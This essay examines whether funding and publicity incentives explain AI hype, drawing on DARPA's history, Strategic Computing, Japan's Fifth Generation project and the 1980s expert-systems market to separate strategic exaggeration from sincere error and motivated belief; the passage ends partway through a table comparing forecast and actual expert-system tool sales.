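# Do Funding and Publicity Incentives Explain AI Hype, Past and Present?

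## The question and the history behind it

Artificial intelligence became a named research field in 1956, and its leading figures have made bold public forecasts ever since. In the late 1950s some of them expected machines to match the human mind within a few decades. In the 1980s they offered programs that would do the work of scarce specialists. Many of those promises failed. Today the heads of the largest AI companies speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. One common explanation for these forecasts is that big promises attract grants, sales and press attention.

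In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna argue that the field's founders wanted favour and money from the Cold War defence establishment and made "huge claims with little to no empirical support" to get them. They argue that today's boosters use the same practices but mainly chase market valuations. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regard company leaders' AGI forecasts as marketing spin, and that such forecasts help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, had encountered a version of the argument that doesn't involve motives, which holds that people repeatedly over-hyped AI in the past, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well.

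Spelled out, the usual argument has four steps.

1. Incentives produced the overpromising of the past. The sections on DARPA funding, on the Fifth Generation and the expert-systems market, and on what the early forecasters believed all bear on this, as does the one on why exaggeration and belief are hard to tell apart.
2. The same incentives exist now. The evidence comes in the sections on today's capability claims and on warnings of catastrophe, which some critics read as a sales pitch.
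3. So claims by today's interested sources deserve little weight. An interested source is a speaker who gains if people believe the claim, whether or not it is true. Two sections matter here, one comparing such speakers' claims with results and one working out the size of the discount.
4. So perhaps all strong claims about AI deserve little weight, whoever makes them. That would include disinterested sources, people with no material gain from being believed, and they have a section of their own before the conclusion.

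Some people have more at stake in an AGI forecast than others. A chief executive raising money has a lot at stake, a retired professor with no shares has almost nothing, and a university researcher whose next grant depends on the field's reputation falls somewhere in between.

Neither conclusion introduced by "so" in the list follows automatically. A company that has tested an unreleased model has a reason to exaggerate, but it also knows things about the model that outsiders don't, and it isn't obvious which should count for more. Extending the suspicion to people with no stake is even weaker, because they lack the incentive that made the interested speakers suspect.

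### Hype, overpromising and AGI

Hype here means public claims about a technology that run ahead of the evidence available at the time. Overpromising means committing to a result or a date that the speaker's group then fails to meet. A claim can be one without being the other, though some are both. In 1957 Herbert Simon, speaking for himself and his collaborator Allen Newell, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. The forecast was hype, given what programs could do in 1957, and it missed its date by thirty years, but IBM's Deep Blue did beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

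Some scholars include more in their definition of hype. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, a 2026 paper on the language of AI, cites a definition of hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) goes further and treats hype as something people use deliberately to achieve economic, cultural and political objectives. That may well describe a lot of hype, but it is better to treat motive as a separate question, because including it in the definition assumes the first step of the argument before anyone has looked at the history.

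Claims about AGI are harder to check because nobody agrees on a test for it. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." In the same briefing, he acknowledged that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing" and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Even if one rejects that conclusion, a claim that the AGI era has arrived can't fail on a known date, as Simon's chess forecast did, so it is harder to fault the speaker for overpromising or to credit the speaker with being right.

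### Who paid, and for which promises

The argument relies on the history outlined below. Many of the figures for the earlier decades come from Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), a history of AI in the United States.

- From the early 1960s the main funder of American AI was ARPA, the defence research agency that the United States founded in 1958 and renamed DARPA in 1972. It gave laboratories at MIT and Stanford generous sums without formal competitive review, while their leaders talked of machines with general human intelligence.
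- In the 1970s the terms tightened. Congress barred the agency in 1973 from funding work without a direct military purpose, and in Britain a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill preceded deep cuts; the roboticist Hans Moravec later blamed researchers' own escalating promises for the American cuts.
- In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for new computers and AI software, which Garvey puts at $500 million and Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022), in *A Brief History of AI*, at more than $1.3 billion. After a campaign by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum about the Japanese threat, the United States replied with an industrial research consortium, MCC, and with DARPA's billion-dollar Strategic Computing Initiative.
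- Private money poured into expert systems over the same years, with investment of around $1 billion in 1985 alone by the estimate that Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives. By the early 1990s the market had collapsed.
- The present wave runs on private capital at another scale: Senator cites a figure of more than $252 billion for corporate AI investment in 2024. Its central promise is AGI, and Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI's executives think it may already be here.

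An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes how "knowledge engineers" interviewed a specialist, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist for a correction. The best-known example, XCON, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into manufacturing configurations. Its first release had 480 rules, and the company boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. The product was real, but vendors and enthusiasts overpromised how widely expert systems would spread.

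Muehlhauser concluded that the hype of the 1980s was mostly about commercially useful, narrow programs, and that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Someone who says that researchers promised human-level machines in every boom, and failed every time, is therefore counting one episode of failed promises as two. The expert-systems boom of the 1980s is good evidence about how markets and governments reward promises, but much weaker evidence about the reliability of AGI forecasts.

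The collapse in AI funding and interest that follows a boom, when high expectations fail, is usually called an AI winter. The phrase was already in circulation when Drew McDermott of Yale used it at a 1984 conference panel, the transcript of which was published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). McDermott described a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapses, every startup fails and "you can't get money for anything connected with AI". He thought this unlikely, but much of it happened within about five years.

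Conventional histories count two AI winters, one in the 1970s and one from the late 1980s. Toosi and colleagues blame the first on media hype and on experts' exaggerations. Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, disputes that it took place. Membership of SIGART, the main American computing society's special interest group for AI, grew from 1,241 when the Lighthill report appeared in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Haigh also traces the 1973 law to Vietnam-era worries about military power over university research, which had little to do with whether AI laboratories had kept their promises. Membership figures don't show how the elite laboratories fared, and Haigh grants that they may have suffered. Still, a funding cut is weaker evidence of a broken promise than the word "winter" suggests.

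The pattern also does not settle how the present wave will end. Senator, who wants AI researchers to learn caution from the expert-systems years, lists three ways a boom can end: disillusionment, a slow deflation to realistic use, and what he calls explosion, where the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He puts the internet in the last group and does not rule out the same outcome for large language models.

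### Three kinds of false promise

Suppose three people each announce that within three years a program will translate contracts as well as a professional, and all three turn out to be wrong.

Strategic exaggeration means claiming more than one believes in order to gain money, attention or influence. For example, a laboratory director whose own tests suggest that a goal is ten years away might promise it sooner in a grant proposal because a rival has promised it in four.

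A sincere error is a false forecast that the forecaster believed for reasons unrelated to gain. For example, a tenured professor with no grant pending predicts over lunch that his language program's error rate, which halved in the past year, will keep halving. He turns out to be wrong because the early gains came from easy sentences.

A founder tells investors it will take three years, and her company will close in the spring if they turn her down. She has seen test results as discouraging as the laboratory director's, but she has found a reason to set each one aside and would now bet her savings on her estimate. Without the company, she would have said ten years. She holds a motivated belief, which is sincere but shaped by what she stands to gain or would like to be true. Psychologists have produced such beliefs in experiments, so there is reason to distinguish them from lies.

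Researchers who study large construction projects have faced the same problem of sorting out why forecasts fail for decades. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) divides failed forecasts into honest mistakes, strategic deception and bad luck. Bad luck is included because a reasonable promise can fail when a sponsor runs short of money. Haigh notes, for example, that budget cuts under President Reagan helped shrink Strategic Computing.

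People can make large, honest mistakes in predicting how long their work will take, even with no money at stake. In one experiment that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe, psychology students tried to estimate realistically when they would finish their theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted. A missed deadline alone is therefore poor evidence that someone had a motive to be optimistic.

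Their comparison of railways with roads points the other way. Promoters of rail projects typically compete against one another for discretionary grants, while road money tends to come in blocks that no single project has to compete for. Forecasters overestimated rail ridership by around 100 per cent on average and showed no such bias for roads. In a study of 234 projects, deliberate slanting was among the stated main causes of bad traffic forecasts for a quarter of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Road planners also get more practice, so incentives may not explain the whole gap. Still, this is about as close to a controlled comparison as the subject offers, and closer than anything in the history of AI.

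Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect honest mistakes where feedback is slow or rare, and deception where the forecaster's interests differ from the funder's. Weather forecasters get quick feedback and have no reason to lie, and their forecasts are good. Computer-game companies release titles often enough to know how long one takes, yet they keep announcing dates they miss, to pre-empt sales of rival products. The largest errors come where both conditions hold. AI in the 1960s surely met both, since nobody had built a thinking machine and the forecasters needed a sponsor. Its big errors are therefore unsurprising, but this doesn't show whether honest mistakes or deception contributed more. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) offers a rule of thumb that deliberate misrepresentation explains more as political and organisational pressure rises, and self-deception explains more as it falls,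 but using this rule requires measuring the pressure separately from the errors.

### Why the difference matters to a listener

The laboratory director privately expects ten years but tells her audience three. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this asymmetric information and list it among the conditions that make deception more likely. A planner in one of the interview studies they draw on said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs." An audience can try to uncover a hidden forecast by asking for the internal test results or by making the promoter share the loss if the project fails, and a historian can look for it in private letters and memos. These methods would reveal nothing new about the professor's forecast, because he announced the one he privately holds.

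The remedies differ too. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, argued that executives misled by their own optimism will be glad to correct it by taking the "outside view", forecasting from the record of similar projects instead of the details of their own plan. Executives who deliberately distort their forecasts to get a venture started don't want to correct them. Both remedies fit the founder poorly, because she has no second forecast to disclose and has a strong reason to conclude that the outside view doesn't apply to her company.

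The most important difference for the four-step argument is who else to listen to. If past overpromising was mostly strategic exaggeration or motivated belief, then well-informed people with nothing to gain should have made better forecasts, and the sensible response today is to seek such people out. If it was mostly sincere error, having no financial interest would not have protected anyone, and disinterested experts today might be just as wrong as company executives. The first step therefore weakens the last, because the more of the historical record incentives explain, the less reason that record gives to distrust people who don't have them. To apply to everyone, the argument needs a further premise, perhaps that disinterested people get their opinions about AI from interested ones.

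## The case that research funding drove overpromising at DARPA

The roboticist Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, recalled that researchers' promises in their first funding proposals to ARPA were "much too optimistic" and that their results fell well short. They felt unable to promise less in the next proposal than in the first, "so they promised more". Garvey quotes this account from Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI.

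Suppose a laboratory is building a program to understand spoken sentences, and each of its grants lasts three years.

| Grant | Sentences understood: promised | Privately expected | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Second | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 80% | 45% | 45% |

The first promise is a sincere error, because the researchers expect to reach 60%. Three years later they know how hard the problem is and expect to reach only 40% by the end of the second grant. But they have already promised 60%, and asking for new money to reach 40% would look like an admission of failure, so they write 70%. From then on they exaggerate strategically. The sponsor sees only the promises and the results, and the first two grants both end 30 points short, so the sponsor can't tell that the researchers believed the first promise but not the second.

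This explanation only works if the sponsor would turn down a smaller promise yet keep paying after a miss. It's doubtful that ARPA did both in the 1960s. Thomas Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that the agency supported its favoured laboratories without asking them to commit to specific deliverables. That would have given them less reason to exaggerate what they could achieve. Moravec's account is also one person's recollection. Comparing a series of old proposals with the researchers' private estimates would provide much better evidence.

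### The perceptron and the speech programme

Military sponsors were attracting extravagant publicity for AI before ARPA funded any AI research. In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a simple network of simulated neurons that adjusts its connections when it makes a mistake. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed it with Navy money. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The reporters had seen an IBM computer learn, after fifty attempts, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The Navy also said it would take about a year and $100,000 to build a perceptron that could read and write. Rosenblatt's group later built a machine that learned to sort simple shapes and letters.

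This was hype, and the newspaper attributed the boldest expectation to the Navy, which sponsored the work. Rosenblatt contributed to it by telling reporters that perceptrons might explore other planets. But the episode doesn't show what he or the Navy's officials privately expected, so it is as consistent with motivated belief as with strategic exaggeration.

Speech Understanding Research, which ARPA launched in 1971, came with much more careful promises. A study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon set the targets in advance. Within five years, a system should handle connected speech from several cooperative speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences on a narrow task. In 1976 the best system, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, understood about 95% of its test sentences with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Two of its rivals understood fewer than half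 of theirs. But Harpy accepted only sentences that fitted a small fixed grammar, and it processed speech far more slowly than people talk.

George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, cut speech funding drastically. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), he did so because the research had failed to reach its benchmarks. But Dennis Klatt's 1977 review of the programme credits the Harpy system with meeting the written targets. Most likely, the researchers met the targets on a task so restricted that a sponsor looking for a usable product saw little value in the result. If so, the speech programme is a poor example of a broken promise, although it is often presented as one.

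### Did broken promises cause the cuts of the 1970s?

According to Moravec, ARPA's managers felt duped, decided to teach some of the researchers a lesson, and cut contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing. If he is right, the cuts are evidence of how badly AI researchers had overpromised. But the same budgets were also under pressure for several other reasons.

One cause of the funding cuts was the Vietnam War. Senator Mike Mansfield attached a provision to the Defense Appropriation Act of 1970 that barred the Defense Department from doing basic research. He thought a department failing in Vietnam should concentrate on its primary business. Congress repealed the provision a year later, but the department had already changed its policies and kept the changes. (Haigh dates the restriction to 1973; Roland and Shiman give the earlier date.) The provision applied to every field,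 and it came before both the Lighthill report and the end of the speech programme, so neither can have prompted it. DARPA's whole budget also fell steadily in constant dollars from 1970 to 1976, as its director Robert Fossum told Congress in 1981, and disappointment with a few AI laboratories can't explain that decline.

The British cuts don't fit the simple story either. Haigh writes that the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. The report was therefore less an independent finding that AI had failed than an argument for a decision the council already favoured.

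In his case against a first AI winter, Haigh cites the growth in SIGART's membership and notes that its parent society, the ACM, grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s. If the field's broken promises had become notorious, one would expect a general loss of faith in it, and these figures count against that.

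Some evidence still supports Moravec's account. Under Heilmeier, AI fared worse than other computing research at DARPA. Robert Kahn, who ran the networking projects, had no difficulty justifying them, because the networks worked and the military was already using them. AI researchers had much less to show. So AI's failure to deliver did matter, at least at the few elite laboratories that depended on DARPA.

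Heilmeier, though, mainly complained that AI researchers wouldn't make promises he could check, which is almost the reverse of the complaint Moravec described. He found many AI projects too unstructured and unfocused to fund, and he wanted milestones and a way to measure success. He recalled a delegation of AI researchers telling him that his job was to get money to good people and not ask questions. He thought they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon".

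Some years before Heilmeier arrived, Mansfield's provision gave the agency a reason to play up what AI might achieve. Larry Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office until 1973, recalled that the provision forced the office to defend its research on a different basis, and that the office wrote its submissions to Congress on AI "so that the possible impact was emphasized, not the theoretical considerations". The restriction pushed the agency towards exaggeration, although emphasising impact isn't the same as exaggerating it.

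### How DARPA sold Strategic Computing

The best evidence that funding drove overpromising comes from the Strategic Computing Initiative, because several drafts of its plan survive, as do interviews with their writers. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of the programme and later withdrew its support. The historians never had full access to the agency's files, but they found many documents in the garages and attics of former employees.

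Kahn took over the computing office in 1979 and wanted to restore the basic research funding that had shrunk under Heilmeier. He believed that microelectronics, new computer designs and AI were all ready for major advances. In a September 1982 draft, he asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years, on top of the office's existing spending. He justified the sum by citing competition with Japan and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

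The draft contained few commitments that anyone could check. Kahn listed possible military uses, such as interpreting photographs and assisting pilots, but he expected only one or two to get properly under way within the six years. He thought no one could predict what frontier research would produce, or when. He liked to say that demanding to know was like asking Lewis and Clark, before they set out, to describe what they would find.

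Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from 1981, agreed that the research was worth funding but didn't think he could sell it in that form. He had privately raised the idea with members of Congress and their aides, who were friendly but told him that a request for $600 million or $700 million in new money needed a clear payoff. He wanted named military applications, dates, and a standard for judging success.

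Kahn's next version, in May 1983, went some way towards this. It was now a ten-year plan with three military applications, and the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the main rival. Kahn offered numerical targets for AI, such as a system that would understand 10,000 spoken words in an office and 500 in a very noisy place like a cockpit, but no dates for reaching them. Cooper was still dissatisfied. While Kahn was in hospital for surgery, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had recently joined the agency, rewrite the plan with more emphasis on the military applications. Kahn found the result "inflammatory". Under pressure, he agreed to supply the missing timelines on condition that the report carry no author's name.

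In the finished plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the agency raised the prospect of "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could carry out reconnaissance and attack missions. It also proposed an electronic associate for pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Between them the three projects gave the Army, the Air Force and the Navy something each. DARPA estimated the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. The military applications were central to the sales pitch, but they accounted for only $48 million of the $295 million planned for the first three years, or about 16%. Most of the rest was for general research and equipment, which is what Kahn had wanted from the start. (DARPA did plan to spend more on the applications later.)

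Cooper went further in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee. According to a trade-press report reproduced in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84* (Newman, 1984), he spoke of computers with up to 10,000 times the power of existing machines. He said they would understand ordinary spoken English and help commanders assess a military situation, and that the future balance of military power "could well depend" on applying "superintelligent computers" to advanced weapons. At the time, DARPA was asking to raise the programme's budget from $50 million to $95 million.

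Kahn and Cooper had both visited Japan, and both thought that the Japanese were well behind the United States and heading in the wrong technical direction. But Congress was alarmed, partly because of Edward Feigenbaum's campaign, and Cooper later admitted using the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private conversations with its members. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said. By his own account, Cooper was exaggerating strategically, although about a foreign rival rather than about what AI could do.

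The evidence that funding drove the claims about AI itself is more mixed. The same small group described the same research in drafts written before and after selling it to Congress became the priority. Under that pressure they added dates and weapons, but Kahn had already suggested in his first draft that intelligent machines were within reach, looking forward to computers that would "model human capabilities". He seems to have believed this sincerely. That draft was also a request for money, which may have influenced his belief, but he kept his view of the technology while resisting the kind of promise that would have made the money easier to get.

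### The funder's share of the exaggeration

In Strategic Computing, DARPA itself did much of the exaggerating, whereas in Moravec's account researchers exaggerate and their sponsor eventually catches them. DARPA funded universities but had to ask Congress for its own money, so its managers had their own reasons to make the research sound closer to a finished product than it was.

DARPA's computing office had been doing this for years on a smaller scale, returning university budgets with suggestions on how to label the research so that it would sell in Washington. Roland and Shiman report that the office sometimes rewrote the documents in terms that Congress wanted to hear. Their source is a 1989 interview with Feigenbaum, who had long received DARPA money and was in a position to know, though the account rests on his memory alone.

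The clearest case is the milestones set for the autonomous vehicle. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager responsible, polled experienced computer-vision researchers on what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers too cautious and, by his own account, "sort of added twenty percent" to the figures. The researchers objected strenuously, and he settled for a schedule that he thought too easy and they still thought too hard. DARPA therefore adopted a more ambitious forecast than that of the people who would do the work. Moravec's account lacks this kind of evidence.

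Kelly had a reason other than salesmanship for setting demanding goals. He and Cooper believed such goals would "pull" the technology along faster, and many managers set targets they don't fully expect to meet. But when an agency puts such a target in a plan and uses it to justify a request for money, Congress can't tell that the target is meant to push the staff rather than to forecast results.

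The researchers also bear some responsibility. They were barely separate from the funder. Newell said of DARPA's computing office, IPTO, that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves". When DARPA presented the plan to computer scientists, many doubted the claims but welcomed the money, and they seem to have regarded the exaggeration as the agency's problem. One participant at a 1985 conference said the programme was already a success because "we've got the money". People who benefit from hype have little reason to correct it, even if they didn't write it.

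Cooper had paid for a Defense Science Board study of military uses for the new computers, and in 1984 the study's panel broadly endorsed his applications. Two members dissented: Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360, and Robert Everett, the president of the defence research organisation MITRE. Both doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA claimed. Brooks thought the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able", and he recommended backing powerful small computers, which commercial demand was already improving. His judgement held up well. If incentives were distorting DARPA's forecasts, we would expect roughly this kind of dissent from informed people who weren't selling the programme. But the rest of the panel weren't selling it either, and they endorsed it, so having less at stake clearly wasn't enough to produce a good forecast.

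### What became of the autonomous vehicle

DARPA gave a reconnaissance mission as an example of what the vehicle might do. It would drive itself 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, navigate by landmarks, avoid obstacles, inspect a target and report back. The planners estimated that its vision system would need to process at least 10 billion instructions a second, while existing computers managed 30 to 40 million. They were counting on other parts of the programme to supply the extra computing power while engineers built the vehicle.

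In August 1984 DARPA gave the main contract, for $10.6 million, to the aerospace company Martin Marietta. It soon added an extra public demonstration for May 1985. Roland and Shiman suggest this may have been to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. The vehicle passed, following about a kilometre of road at roughly 3.5 kilometres an hour. The engineers had used mostly off-the-shelf parts to get it ready in time.

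The vehicle improved slowly after that. Shadows, low sun and dirt on the tarmac confused its vision system, and no single method of finding the road worked everywhere. In the summer of 1987 it became the first autonomous vehicle to drive across open country on a route its own software had planned, steering around gullies and bushes. That November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on a road, with a top speed of 20, and slowed to 8 or less to get around plastic rubbish bins.

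The day after that demonstration, a review panel visited the site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He thought they were spending much of their effort looking for existing techniques that would work in the next demonstration, when the vehicle was meant to get laboratories to produce new ones. DARPA dropped the milestones, and in April 1988 it cancelled the vehicle. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the Army had shown little interest. The promises that helped sell the programme had also made the research worse, because Martin Marietta couldn't risk trying anything that might fail in public.

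Carnegie Mellon kept working on autonomous driving with its own vehicles and less publicity, and one of those vehicles later reached 62 miles an hour on a highway. DARPA's planners had therefore set a feasible goal, at least on roads, but they had badly underestimated how long it would take and how much of the problem lay in vision.

The rest of Strategic Computing had equally uneven results. After ten years DARPA still didn't have the general machine intelligence it had set out to build. Vision and expert systems, which had seemed the most promising technologies in 1983, were the greatest disappointments, while speech recognition and natural-language understanding met or exceeded the plan's ambitious goals. Roland and Shiman suspect that the programme was always "a triumph of packaging over substance", and the history of the drafts supports the point about packaging. But the same people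 packaged all four technologies, for the same Congress and under the same pressure for money. Incentives can explain why DARPA attached dates and weapons to its research, but not why it met its goals for speech and missed those for vision. Part of the explanation must be that DARPA's managers, like many of the researchers they funded, sincerely misjudged which problems were hard.

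## The Fifth Generation and the expert-systems market

The Japanese threat that DARPA's director described to Congress was the Fifth Generation project, run by the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). Its planners had worked on it since the late 1970s, consulting Western specialists such as Edward Feigenbaum, and announced it in Tokyo in October 1981. They planned ten years of work in three phases.

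Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, explained the technical plan in The New York Review of Books in October 1983. Ordinary computers carry out one step after another. The Japanese wanted machines that would carry out each step as soon as its data were ready, so that many steps could run at once. They planned to program these machines in a language suited to logic. Together, these were meant to let a computer draw conclusions very quickly from a large store of knowledge.

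According to Garvey, the Fifth Generation project was the first of Japan's post-war national computing projects to centre on basic research, and it included no plans for commercial products. A major goal was to make computers easier to use in Japanese. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a study of the AI companies of the 1980s, cites one scholar who suggested that the difficulty of handling Japanese characters was the main reason for the project. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought national self-respect was an important motive. In a draft for the magazine Reason, *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he described the project as an attempt to "break out of the habit of copying" and do original science.

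Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck gave a much more alarming account in their 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge would soon matter more to a country's wealth than raw materials, and that Japan, which had few raw materials, had to dominate the computer industry and build a "knowledge industry" on top of it. They concluded that Japan was trying to become the world's dominant industrial power, and that the United States might end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted an American programme on the scale of the moon landing.

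MITI's plan contained no such bid for dominance, but Americans had some reason to worry. Tsongas and Tyson noted in *Washington verses Tokyo* (1984) that Japanese firms had captured 70 per cent of the market for the most advanced commercial memory chip, and credited a joint programme between MITI and industry. The Japanese also made large claims for their own project. Its head, Tohru Moto-oka, predicted that Fifth Generation computers would take over physical labour and even eliminate "distortions in values".

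### A threat in place of a promise

Garvey argues that by the late 1970s AI researchers had broken too many promises for funders to trust new ones. Feigenbaum needed another way to raise money, and he could warn Americans about what AI would do for Japan, a competitor. Garvey considers a threat "just as good as a promise" because both commit the speaker to a future course of action.

Feigenbaum was warning about what someone else would do, which arguably strengthens Garvey's case, because a warning is safer for the speaker than a promise. A sponsor can see when a laboratory fails to build the system it promised, but when a danger doesn't materialise, the person who warned of it can say that the response worked. Garvey notes that after the Japanese project ended, American computer scientists called it a failure, and many claimed they had never taken it seriously. He says nobody judged the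 Western programmes by the same standard.

Thirteen corporations backed MCC. Britain set up the Alvey programme, which Garvey puts at $500 million, and the European Community started ESPRIT, at $1.5 billion over five years. Garvey believes that the size of DARPA's budget inspired ESPRIT. If so, Europe was responding to a perceived threat from the American programme, which was itself a response to Japan's.

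The book could have caused only part of this, because American companies founded MCC in late 1982, the year before it appeared, and DARPA's Robert Kahn was already citing Japanese competition in his draft of September 1982. Feigenbaum may have had more effect in person, since he began touring American computer science departments to raise the alarm soon after the Tokyo conference. But MITI's announcement was public, and companies that had just lost the memory-chip market had little need of his warning. A trade article, *Intelligent supercomputers*, called the project a "Japanese computer sputnik" and reported that American firms were stepping up their research in response. Alvey paid for work on chips and software engineering as well as AI.

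Exaggerating the danger from Japan seems to have worked. Paul Tsongas was a United States senator who wanted more public spending on research. In 1984 he and Tyson conceded that portrayals of the Japanese as supermen "were overstated", but added that the portrayals had succeeded in getting people's attention, which they counted as a gain. When politicians recognise an exaggeration and still welcome its effect, they give the next speaker little reason to be careful.

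### Weizenbaum's reply and Feigenbaum's companies

Weizenbaum thought the Japanese ambitions sounded familiar. In 1958 Simon and Newell had written that machines could already think, learn and create, and that the range of problems they could handle would grow to match that of the human mind. If that was true, he remarked, American researchers had been close to the Japanese goals 25 years earlier. He expected some remarkable Japanese hardware over the next decade, but nothing "radically in advance of American designs". He also complained that Feigenbaum and McCorduck promised compelling reasons other than defence for an American programme but gave none.

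Feigenbaum and McCorduck had cited a "long argument" by the mathematician John von Neumann that computers would never be intelligent, but Weizenbaum knew of no such publication. The three continued the dispute in letters that December. Feigenbaum and McCorduck joked that a robot companion Weizenbaum had criticized, which listens tirelessly to old people's stories, was "an obvious sendup", but they didn't produce the von Neumann reference. Weizenbaum replied that he and Feigenbaum had been friends for more than two decades and that he had praised Feigenbaum's research in print, so a personal feud doesn't explain the review.

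His forecast about Japan was good, but his broader claim that it was "absurd" to expect machines to handle the whole range of human problems looks far weaker now than it did in 1983.

Weizenbaum also told his readers that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold AI software, which Phillips names as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. Both sold tools for building expert systems, so Feigenbaum stood to gain if American managers feared falling behind in that technology. As a university researcher, he also stood to gain from more public research money. These interests gave readers of the book good reason to want a second opinion.

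Feigenbaum's companies don't show that he doubted what he wrote, though. Garvey cites a 2007 interview in which Feigenbaum recalled how interested Americans had been in the rise of Japan. This suggests that he knew what would hold an audience's attention, but he could still have believed every word. The interview is much weaker evidence than Cooper's admission about the Japanese threat.

Some evidence suggests that Feigenbaum believed his case. He paid for his tour of computer science departments himself. He had also worked on expert systems since the 1960s, long before he had a company to promote, and had told sceptical colleagues at Carnegie Mellon that they were wasting their time on "toy problems". Someone who thought expert systems were about to transform the economy would be alarmed by another country's national project to build them. On the other hand, he had praised the project in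 his Tokyo speech and called for more international collaboration, then went home and warned against it, so he seems to have fitted his message to his audience. The tour may also have been a sensible investment, since he had two companies. Most likely, he believed in the technology before he had money in it, and his belief in the Japanese threat was at least partly motivated by self-interest.

### Selling expert systems

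A software company has to persuade investors to buy its shares and customers to buy its product, often within the same year. Curt Monash, who worked with AI vendors in the 1980s, recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that Teknowledge was the most hyped of the expert-systems companies. It had the support of well-known Stanford professors, and its standard demonstration used about 40 rules to choose a wine for a meal. When Monash suggested something more serious, the company said it lacked the resources. This worried him, and he writes that he should have paid more attention to the warning. He also helped Teknowledge raise money, for which he received the biggest investment-banking bonus of his career. He doesn't say that the bonus affected his judgement, but motivated beliefs can form in such situations.

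Monash also writes that Inference Corporation advertised its product as faster than its rivals', and that this claim "actually became true" some time after the company began making it.

Phillips finds a more basic problem in what the vendors promised. They expected to sell expert-systems software as a finished product that a customer's computer department could install after a little training. But fitting the software to each customer and entering the specialist's knowledge took a great deal of work, and few departments could manage it alone. The vendors ended up doing much of it themselves, as consultants. Venture capitalists pressed them for more products, because an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, while a consulting business can grow only by hiring more people. Investors therefore rewarded the claim that expert systems were easy to install.

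The initial promise was probably a sincere error, however. Many of the founders came from leading university laboratories and had designed software for programmers like themselves, and Phillips thinks they underestimated how hard it would be for others to use. Pressure from investors then gave the companies a reason not to correct the error.

Some financiers were sceptical from the start. At a 1983 colloquium at MIT, the venture capitalist Frederick Adler called AI "faddish". William Janeway, an investment banker, thought only some parts of AI's future deserved financing, possibly those that no longer counted as AI. Investors profit from a boom if they sell in time but lose money if they believe a false promise, so their incentives don't all favour hype.

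### Forecast sales and actual sales

One prediction put the expert-systems market at $4 billion, but the actual market was an order of magnitude smaller, according to Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995).

*Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), from a Cutter Information Corp. trade newsletter edited by Paul Harmon, compares Harmon's forecasts for 1989 with his estimates of what vendors had sold. The figures cover tools, which were software that customers used to build their own expert systems.

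| Type of tool | Units forecast for 1989 | Estimated units sold |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, for PCs and workstations | 7,000 | 4,500 |
| Mainframe | 400 | 237 |
| Lisp-based | 1,100 | 970 |
| For a specific problem or application | 200 | more than 200 |

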